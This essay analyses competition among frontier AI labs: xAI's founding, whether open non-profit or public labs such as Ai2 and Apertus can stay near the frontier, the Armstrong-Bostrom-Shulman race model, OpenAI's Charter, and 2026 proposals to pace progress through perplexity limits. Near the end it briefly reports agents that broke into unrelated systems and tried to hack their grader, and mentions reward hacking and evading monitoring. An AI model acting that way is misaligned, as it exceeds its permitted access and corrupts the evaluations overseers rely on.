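When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he told the others that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself. By 2023 he thought OpenAI needed one too, and he said in a television interview that April that he wanted to create a third option beside the two companies. He launched xAI a few months later.

xAI reached the frontier within about two years, largely because Musk could raise money and build data centres very fast. It succeeded in adding another competing developer, but it has the weakest internal checks of the labs that grew out of OpenAI. It started as a public benefit corporation under Nevada law and gave up that status in 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, whose sale of shares concentrated power in Musk's hands, so he now has roughly the kind of control over xAI that Brockman and Sutskever refused him over OpenAI.

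Only other companies and governments can restrain Musk there, and the companies have reasons to avoid a fight. SpaceXAI, his counterweight lab, rents part of its data centres to two of its competitors, Anthropic and Google.

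## Whether an open, non-profit lab can stay near the frontier

In a memo of 31 January 2018, reproduced in full in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Andrej Karpathy gave Musk the idea of attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy also wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse" by helping Google for free. This objection applies to any open lab that is much smaller than its rival.

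### Karpathy's free-copying argument

Ideas are easy to copy, and Karpathy thought a company like Google could re-implement any published advance almost immediately. Compute, however, is expensive. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed that they had since grown to about half a billion dollars a year. Google's parent company made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so it could afford this even if DeepMind earned nothing.

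An AI system's ability depends on both ideas and compute. Karpathy believed that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s, that most progress came from scale, and that a new algorithm was "inert" without scale. It follows that a published idea is most useful to whoever has the most compute.

Suppose a lab's ability equals its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. The leader has ten units of chips, a large rival has eight, and an open non-profit has one. The non-profit then discovers a method that doubles efficiency.

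| Situation | Leader | Large rival | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| The non-profit keeps the method secret | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| The non-profit publishes the method | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| The leader already had the method, and the non-profit keeps it secret | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| The leader already had the method, and the non-profit publishes it | 20 | 16 | 2 |

If the method is new to the leader, publishing it leaves the leader ten times ahead of the non-profit instead of five. That is the same ratio as before the discovery, but the leader's ability has doubled. If something dangerous requires 18 units, publishing has made it possible for the leader and for nobody else.

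The leader's advantage can also grow, because some methods, like the transformer, work better at large scale. If a new method tripled the leader's efficiency but raised the non-profit's by only 50%, a tenfold lead would become twentyfold.

Publishing narrows the gap if the leader already had the method. The leader then gains nothing, while the large rival doubles its ability, so the leader's advantage over that rival falls from 2.5 times to 1.25 times. In this case, a non-profit can help restrain the leader without getting near the frontier.

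An open lab can also keep up more easily if there are many followers and the leader has few secret methods. As in Kokotajlo's toy model, those methods then give the leader only a short lead over a fast-growing pool of public ones, though the leader still has more chips.

Karpathy's argument was probably stronger in 2018 than it is now. Google published much of its research then, so an idea that was new to OpenAI was more likely to be new to Google too. The leaders now publish little and spend billions of dollars a year on experiments, so they may already know much of what a small lab discovers. A small lab also cannot discover methods that only prove useful in very large experiments, and those may be the secrets that matter most.

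His premise about quick copying is also too simple. Bostrom points out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its inventor can briefly have a monopoly on it even after publishing. And a company with more compute has to recognise a good idea before it can use it, which Google was slow to do with its own transformer.

The weights of a weaker model are of little use to a leading developer that has a better one, but a new training method or a good dataset may help it a great deal. A non-profit that wants to spread AI without helping the leader should therefore publish its weights more readily than its methods, although this makes it less open in the scientific sense.

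### What a non-profit can raise

A rich donor could pay for one frontier training run, but staying at the frontier costs far more. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If that share held in the third quarter, the company spent about $6.6 billion on these, or $72 million a day. This figure leaves out the cost of serving customers, because a non-profit might have few.

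Donors have given AI research sums that would be large in most other fields. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* mentions $26 million for a programme on AI ethics at MIT and Harvard, and $350 million that Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment company Blackstone, gave MIT for a college of computing. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation promised in March to give away $1 billion over the following year. The table compares these and other sums with Anthropic's spending.

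| Money | Amount | How long it would pay for Anthropic's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to OpenAI's non-profit, as OpenAI reported them in 2024 | About $135 million | 2 days |
| Five-year project at the Allen Institute for AI | $152 million | 2 days |
| Schwarzman's gift to MIT | $350 million | 5 days |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants for one year | $1 billion | 2 weeks |
| The whole foundation that mainly funds the Allen Institute | $3.1 billion | 6 weeks |

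The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is much larger than its grants. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake in the company at $130 billion in October 2025. Spending 5 per cent of that each year would come to $6.5 billion, about a quarter of the current annual cost of Anthropic's research compute. But the foundation has promised its money mainly to health research and to reducing AI's harm to jobs, the economy and mental health. Its wealth also depends on OpenAI's success, so it has good reason not to fund a rival.

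A lab can follow the leader with less compute than the leader has. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated in April 2026 that the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China, and a lead of about seven months as a result. If the same relationship holds for a single lab, one with a tenth of Anthropic's research compute could stay about seven months behind. This would cost $2.6 billion a year. No charity has given that much to an AI lab, but a large government could easily afford it.

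### What open non-profit and public labs have built

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in Seattle in 2014. Its OLMo language models are "fully open", which means that Ai2 publishes the training data, the code, partly trained versions and the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 trained a model with 32 billion parameters in about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, this cost $2.75 million, less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of Grok 4.

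The true cost was higher. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Ai2 also used 4.9 million hours of chip time on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to generate training data. Those chips differ from H100s, so the hours do not convert directly into dollars, but they were a large public subsidy.

The result was very good for the money. An improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 96 per cent on the MATH competition problems and 57.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, trained on about six times as much text, scored 95 and 67 per cent. Ai2 had caught up with DeepSeek's R1 in mathematics but not in broad scientific knowledge, and R1, a much larger model from about a year earlier, was no longer at the frontier.

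Ai2 has lost several of the people who did this work. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on frontier AI, and its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire later reported that at least ten former staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Six of the researchers it named are among the roughly 30 core contributors to *Olmo 3*.

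Money was part of the reason. Ai2's main funder, a foundation created under Allen's instructions, stopped giving it an overall annual budget and began asking for proposals. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* adds that the foundation prefers practical uses of AI to expensive frontier research. This is a reasonable choice for a charity, which may do more good by spending $100 million on medicine or conservation than on a model that is out of date within months.

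Ai2 still does useful work. On 30 November it began a series of releases that it says includes AI agents for scientific research and tools for studying how models learn. The first release was five small language models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news item, reports that Ai2 published 1,707 partly trained versions along with them. These models are valuable to researchers with little computing power, but they do not restrain Anthropic or OpenAI.

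Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, released in September 2025. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the main run took about three months and over 6 million chip-hours, and at times used 4,096 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12 million. The whole machine has 10,752 of these chips, about 1 per cent of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, and the AI team had to share it with climate scientists and others.

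Apertus scored only 36 per cent on MATH and 28 per cent on GPQA in Ai2's tests. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The comparison with Olmo 3.1 Think is a little unfair, because Apertus is not a reasoning model. But Ai2's previous model wasn't one either, and it scored 49 per cent on MATH and 36 per cent on GPQA with less than half the parameters.

Besides aiming for a high score, the Swiss team built Apertus to serve the public interest and make Switzerland less dependent on foreign technology, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The model covers many languages, and the team respected the wishes of website owners who did not want AI developers to use their text.

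Some of these rules made the model worse. *Apertus* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with a smaller version of the model, removing fine-tuning data with unsuitable licences lowered the average score on 13 tests by about 6 per cent. A public lab will often have to follow stricter rules than its competitors, and it can't count on making up the difference with more compute.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 and relied on donated computing. In February 2022, less than two years after GPT-3 came out, they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 and was one of the largest open language models of its time. EleutherAI then became a non-profit institute and turned mainly to studying how models work, along with producing shared datasets and testing software. The volunteers showed that outsiders could learn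 to train large models, but their models never came close enough to OpenAI's to restrain the company.

The most ambitious open programme of 2026 is at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a government-backed university in Abu Dhabi. On 3 September, when it was 16 months old, the institute released six fully open models called K2 Horizon. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) says that the largest has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters he wanted to show that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive".

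K2 Horizon, from Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That was four points below Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June and ten below Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July, apparently on the same version of the index. K2 Horizon was therefore at least two months behind the best open models from companies and further behind the closed leaders, but it came much closer to the frontier than Ai2 or the Swiss team did.

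The main training run for the largest of the six K2-Horizon models may have cost only about $6 million in chip time. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the amount of text. By this rule, Apertus needed about six times as much computation as Olmo 3, and it did take about six times as many chip-hours. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that four of the six models share a collection of 22 trillion tokens. If the largest is one of them, it needed about three times as much computation as Olmo 3, which gives the estimate of roughly $6 million. That figure excludes experiments, later training and the production of about 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text, which together probably cost far more.

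### Why companies give away stronger models

Companies build the best open models because they can spend more and expect something in return. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a better way to extract hard-to-reach ore. Even if every competitor copies the technique, the company profits because it owns such ore. Similarly, an AI company can give away a model and earn money from something that the model makes more valuable. Publishing also helps a company recruit, because researchers want others to see their work.

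Nvidia gains from almost any popular open model, since people need chips to run it. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Nvidia builds open models and has invested heavily in three other developers of them. One of these, Reflection AI, has raised more than $2 billion, about 15 times as much as OpenAI's non-profit received in donations, but had not released a model when the article appeared in August.

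Moonshot gives away the weights of its Kimi K3 model and also sells access to it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, so few customers can run the model themselves. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives Moonshot's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Other companies with enough chips can download the weights and offer the same service, which limits what Moonshot can charge.

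These motives weaken as a company catches up. A follower has no lead to protect, and a free model brings it users who would otherwise choose the leader. Once its model is among the best, the company can charge for access, so releasing the weights gives up more revenue. Alibaba already withholds some models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* noted in December 2025 that Alibaba had published Qwen models with up to 235 billion parameters but not its largest, Qwen3-Max. If companies stopped publishing new weights, the old ones would soon be of little use for competing with a leader.

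Investors can also discourage open releases. The American startup Arcee trained its Trinity Large model in 33 days on a budget of about $20 million. Joe Floyd, an early investor, told the Wall Street Journal that other investors repeatedly refused to fund Arcee because its success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. Floyd was trying to raise money for Arcee, so he may have preferred to blame competing investments rather than doubts about the company. Many investors did question whether a free model could earn enough.

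A non-profit's main advantage over an open company is that it could promise in its founding documents to keep publishing, and has no shareholders who would gain from breaking the promise. But its free models may also weaken the restraints on the leading developer, because they take customers from the leader's weaker commercial rivals as well as from the leader. Bostrom cites an economic model in which, only under some assumptions, donated research displaces so much commercial research that the total falls. A non-profit could reduce this risk by concentrating on work that companies neglect.

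### The Human Genome Project and Celera

A public project has kept pace with a private rival before. The Human Genome Project, a largely public international effort, set out in 1990 to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do the same in three years for about $300 million and sell access to the results. Many scientists feared a private monopoly on the genome, much as OpenAI's founders feared one on AI.

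From 1996 the public laboratories had a policy of releasing new DNA sequence within 24 hours, so Celera could download all of it. In the company's 2001 paper, its own data covered the genome about five times over, and public data covered it almost three more times, more than a third of the total. Celera restricted access to its own data, so the public laboratories could not use them in the same way. Karpathy later warned about this kind of one-sided copying.

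The public project still succeeded. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, the public laboratories finished in 2003, and Celera made its human data public in 2005. Openness also had lasting benefits. The economist Heidi Williams found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the genes they covered by roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

Public money mattered a great deal to the Human Genome Project, which cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, or around $6.5 billion today. Much of this went on maps, better machines and other species. The public draft cost about $300 million, similar to Celera's original estimate. When Celera appeared, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding so that its laboratory could read a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The public side never had to catch a much richer rival. The same $6.5 billion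 would cover about three months of Anthropic's research compute, and no government has offered an open lab close to that much.

The genome was also a finite goal. Once the sequence was public, nobody could monopolise it, even if a company had finished first. Celera's use of public data didn't make the public version less complete. AI has no such endpoint, and a leader that copies a non-profit's ideas can use them to move further ahead. A public project might complete a particular dataset or safety test, so the genome comparison is much more encouraging for that kind of work than for a frontier lab.

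AI labs can release their work frequently, as Ai2 and the Abu Dhabi institute have shown by publishing partly trained models. But few people outside research can use a half-trained model, whereas half of a genome is useful to a doctor who studies a gene in that half. Publishing the human genome also put few people in danger, but a lab with very capable AI may have good reason to delay publishing it for safety. So AI most clearly meets the condition that rivals will use whatever the lab publishes, which helped Celera more than the public project.

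### What a lab would need to stay close

A counterweight lab needs enough chips to run experiments, train models and run the finished models, from a supply that neither the leader nor the leader's allies can cut off. Money alone may not be enough to get them. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. An American non-profit would face no export controls, but if it rented chips from Amazon or Google, it would depend on companies that own part of Anthropic.

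The lab also has to stay close enough to the leader to reproduce a dangerous new ability before the leader can use it to gain lasting power. If ten times the compute always gives a seven-month lead, staying within three months of the leader would take about 37 per cent of its research compute, or $10 billion a year at Anthropic's present rate. Staying within twelve months would take about 2 per cent, or half a billion dollars a year. These figures extrapolate from a single rough estimate about two countries, so they are useful mainly for showing how steeply the cost rises as the gap narrows.

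If AI research speeds up, a gap that is tolerable now may become too large. A lab could stay close enough to the frontier for years and then fall too far behind in the period it was created for.

Finally, the lab needs funding that grows as fast as the leader's spending and doesn't come from people who would profit if the lab gave up its purpose. If the leader's research spending tripled every year, staying seven months behind would cost $2.6 billion in the first year, $8 billion in the second and $23 billion in the third. A good model would also attract investors, as well as employers who want to hire the people who built it. OpenAI turned to investors when donations could not cover its costs, and Ai2 lost much of its OLMo team within months of its best model.

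Donors or governments would therefore have to commit the money before the lab succeeded, in a form they could not easily withdraw. Of today's open labs, the one in Abu Dhabi has the best chance of getting enough money and chips, because a rich state supports it. But a lab that depends on one government would struggle to restrain that government or a company it favoured.

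## Whether adding a lab makes the race more dangerous

A lab that stays close to the leader also reduces the time the leader can spend on safety testing without losing its lead. A developer six months ahead can test a dangerous system for up to six months and still finish first. If a new lab gets to within one month of the leader, the leader can test for only one month. Bostrom worries that competition could become so close that no developer could win while using any safety method that slows development or reduces performance.

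Anthropic used part of its lead in this way in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that holding Claude Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If a rival had been only a few weeks behind, the same delay could have let it overtake Anthropic. However, Anthropic's engineers were already using Mythos that spring, so the delay did more to limit misuse by customers than to slow the company's research.

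### A model of the race

The best-known formal treatment of the problem is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and an upper limit µ.
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
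- e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

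The limit µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, one point seldom changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, a reckless team with no skill beats a team that has the highest possible skill and takes every precaution.

When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ, the follower's best choice depends on the leader's safety level, s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s(1 − e). The follower therefore lets the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

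Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If a third team then enters only 0.1 behind the leader, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If the third team enters 0.8 behind, the leader's safety level and the chance of disaster stay the same. A counterweight lab has to be close to the leader to restrain it, but in this model a new lab is dangerous because it is close to the leader.

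The risk also depends on the newcomer's motives. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation also works with different values. If the third team entered 0.1 behind with an enmity of only 0.1, it would rather let a careful leader win than take extra risks, and the chance of disaster would stay at 40 per cent. But people found a counterweight lab because they dread the leader's success, and Musk's view of DeepMind suggests an enmity close to 1.

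### More teams and more information

Before anyone knows how large the gap will be, the chance of disaster is an average over all possible levels of skill. Armstrong and colleagues calculate this average for three cases.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But there is a 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway, in which case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

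If each team knows only its own skill, a team with skill c chooses a safety level of c/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1, or complete safety if c is at least k. The chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) when µ is below k, and k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety depends on the gap, as in the example. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is above e, the chance is that expression plus (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n). The table gives the results for µ = 2.

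| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column, and halving the enmity lowers it or leaves it at zero. Information about skill usually raises the danger, because teams that know they are evenly matched also know that a little recklessness could decide the race. It can lower the danger when skill matters less and the teams are not very hostile. For example, with two teams, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the danger is 42 per cent if everyone's skill is public and 56 per cent if each team knows only its own.

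More teams can also make the race safer. When each team knows only its own skill, only unskilled teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be unskilled when there are more teams. If µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. But leading developers can see their rivals' products and test scores, so today's industry is usually closer to the case in which all teams know each other's skill, at least for released models.

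### What the model leaves out

In the model, a lone team has no reason to take risks because it cannot lose the race. A real monopolist might still be careless because it underestimates the danger, wants its profits sooner or fears a rival that doesn't exist. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but it continued at full speed after Allied investigators found, by the end of 1944, that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over it.

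The model also treats every AI that works as a success, even if the winner uses it to become a dictator. Enmity measures how much the other teams would mind, but the model leaves out the interests of everyone outside the race. It can therefore show how a new lab adds to the risk of accidents, but it can't be used to weigh that against the risk of concentrated power, which the lab is meant to reduce.

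Two other assumptions in the model probably exaggerate the danger. The first is that safety work always slows a developer down, whereas in practice some of it makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The second is that there is only one prize. If several developers can succeed and earn money, coming second is less disastrous, so they have less reason to take risks.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements to their model, including uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a race that unfolds step by step. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, takes up the last of these by modelling a race over many rounds, and finds that the length of the race is crucial. When supremacy is close, teams that ignore safety win and society is worse off. When it is far off, society gains under some conditions if developers take more risks. A counterweight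 lab founded years before AI becomes dangerous may therefore do little harm at first and much more near the end of the race.

### Whether OpenAI started the race

The blogger Ben Hoffman accused OpenAI of making this problem worse in a 2017 essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that DeepMind had once been so far ahead that it could stop and check its work if it was about to do something really dangerous. OpenAI then became a credible close competitor, and Hoffman thought the resulting race made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. He also argued that by publishing its results, OpenAI made it easier for others to compete, some of whom might care less about safety.

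Hoffman also describes how a race between two well-meaning labs could escalate even if neither wants power or money. Each lab trusts itself more than it trusts the other. If the first fears that the second will release something unsafe, it may skip some of its own checks to get there sooner. The second notices the hurry, becomes alarmed and hurries too.

Like Alexander's objection to open AI, this one depends mainly on a fast takeoff. In 2017 Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything very relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI did harm by drawing money and attention away from groups that studied how to control such systems. The foundation Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI more than it had recently given four of those groups combined. OpenAI's work turned out to lead directly to today's frontier models, which weakens his argument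 about diverted money and attention but makes the objection about the race more serious.

Later events support the view that OpenAI hurried Google. Google had built a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not opened it to the general public. Within about ten weeks of that release it announced a public chatbot, Bard, and the following April it merged its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. OpenAI's founding also led to two more labs, Anthropic and xAI, which its founders probably did not expect. In the table, with enmity of 1 and everyone's skill known, going from two teams to five raises the danger from 42 to 67 per cent, though the real figures are unknown.

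One reply is that rivals would have come anyway. Facebook had far more chips than OpenAI in 2017, and Google published the transformer for anyone to use. This is good evidence that a race would have happened without OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it would have started as early. If OpenAI brought the race forward by two years, researchers lost two years in which to learn how to control AI. Every new lab can also use the same excuse, and if each founder reasons, as Altman did in 2015, that somebody will build AI anyway, their labs together create the race.

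A better reply is that Hoffman's careful single project may never have been possible. DeepMind belonged to Google, whose shareholders expected a return. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. So however cautious DeepMind's researchers were, Google would have had the final say over how to use their lead. Someone can still accept Hoffman's argument, but only if they trust Google as well as DeepMind.

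Amodei goes further and argues that another lab can make the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which a careful company publishes its safety methods and attracts staff who care about them, so that competitors have to copy it. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

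Labs do sometimes copy each other's safety commitments. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Amodei admits that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if the best safety practices are still inadequate. The dispute depends on how hard advanced AI is to control, because copying good practices helps a great deal if they are nearly adequate but very little if nobody yet knows what would be.

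### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders saw the danger of a race, and the company's 2018 Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but the Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

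In the race model's terms, the promise reduces OpenAI's enmity towards a careful leader to almost nothing. A leader that believed the promise could take every precaution without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But the leader could rely on the promise only if it knew in advance that OpenAI would judge it careful enough.

OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the clause. It came closest to joining forces with a rival in 2023, when its board proposed a merger with Anthropic. That proposal followed Altman's dismissal, not a finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

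OpenAI itself decides whether the condition has been met, including whether a rival shares its values, how close that rival is and whether OpenAI is closer. Someone could argue that it has now been met, since Anthropic has the highest-ranked public model and presents itself as the careful company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also expects that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But a company three points behind on an index can easily conclude that it is just as close, and OpenAI now has shareholders, who would lose a great deal if it stopped competing.

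The clause also conflicts with OpenAI's original purpose of stopping one developer from dominating, because it promises help to a developer that is about to gain that power. The promise makes sense if the main danger is an accident, but very little sense if the main danger is the leading developer itself. Brockman and Sutskever had fears about Hassabis, so they might not have wanted to assist DeepMind even if it had been extremely careful about safety. The requirement that the developer be "value-aligned" may address this, but a developer's values before it has such power are poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

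### Attempts to slow down together in 2026

In autumn 2026, AI leaders looked for a way to keep several labs at the frontier without having them race. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) cites AI that speeds up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

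He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the idea.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each slowed down a little on their own. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

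Outsiders can't easily check how much such delays achieve. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue at Anthropic during the six weeks, which makes up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. It is still small compared with the time a serious safety problem might take to solve.

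OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman complain that they have to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want companies to keep competing under these limits, partly because competition helps prevent concentration of power.

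If every lab had to stop at the same agreed limit, the leader could spend time on safety without being overtaken, and its rivals could catch up. The limit could therefore reduce both the risk of accidents and the leader's advantage, which neither a lone leader nor an unrestricted race can do.

### The problem of measurement

A shared limit needs a measure that every lab can use. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations. After pretraining, the first stage of training, a model's perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token of text. If the model typically gives the correct token a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is about 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

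Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. The Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

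| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would test finished models, test directly whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research.

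Developers could also manipulate perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though not as good as other ways of slowing down.

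Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much a cap on perplexity could slow progress. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability has risen about half as fast as at the open frontier as a whole (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of closed models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since developers would put more effort into other methods once the cap applied.

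Pachocki acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the race model, such knowledge usually makes teams more reckless. But the model doesn't include agreements between labs, and labs can't keep to a shared limit unless they can check on each other. Sharing the data is therefore likely to help if the labs later agree on a limit, but may do harm otherwise.

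### Competition law, outsiders and China

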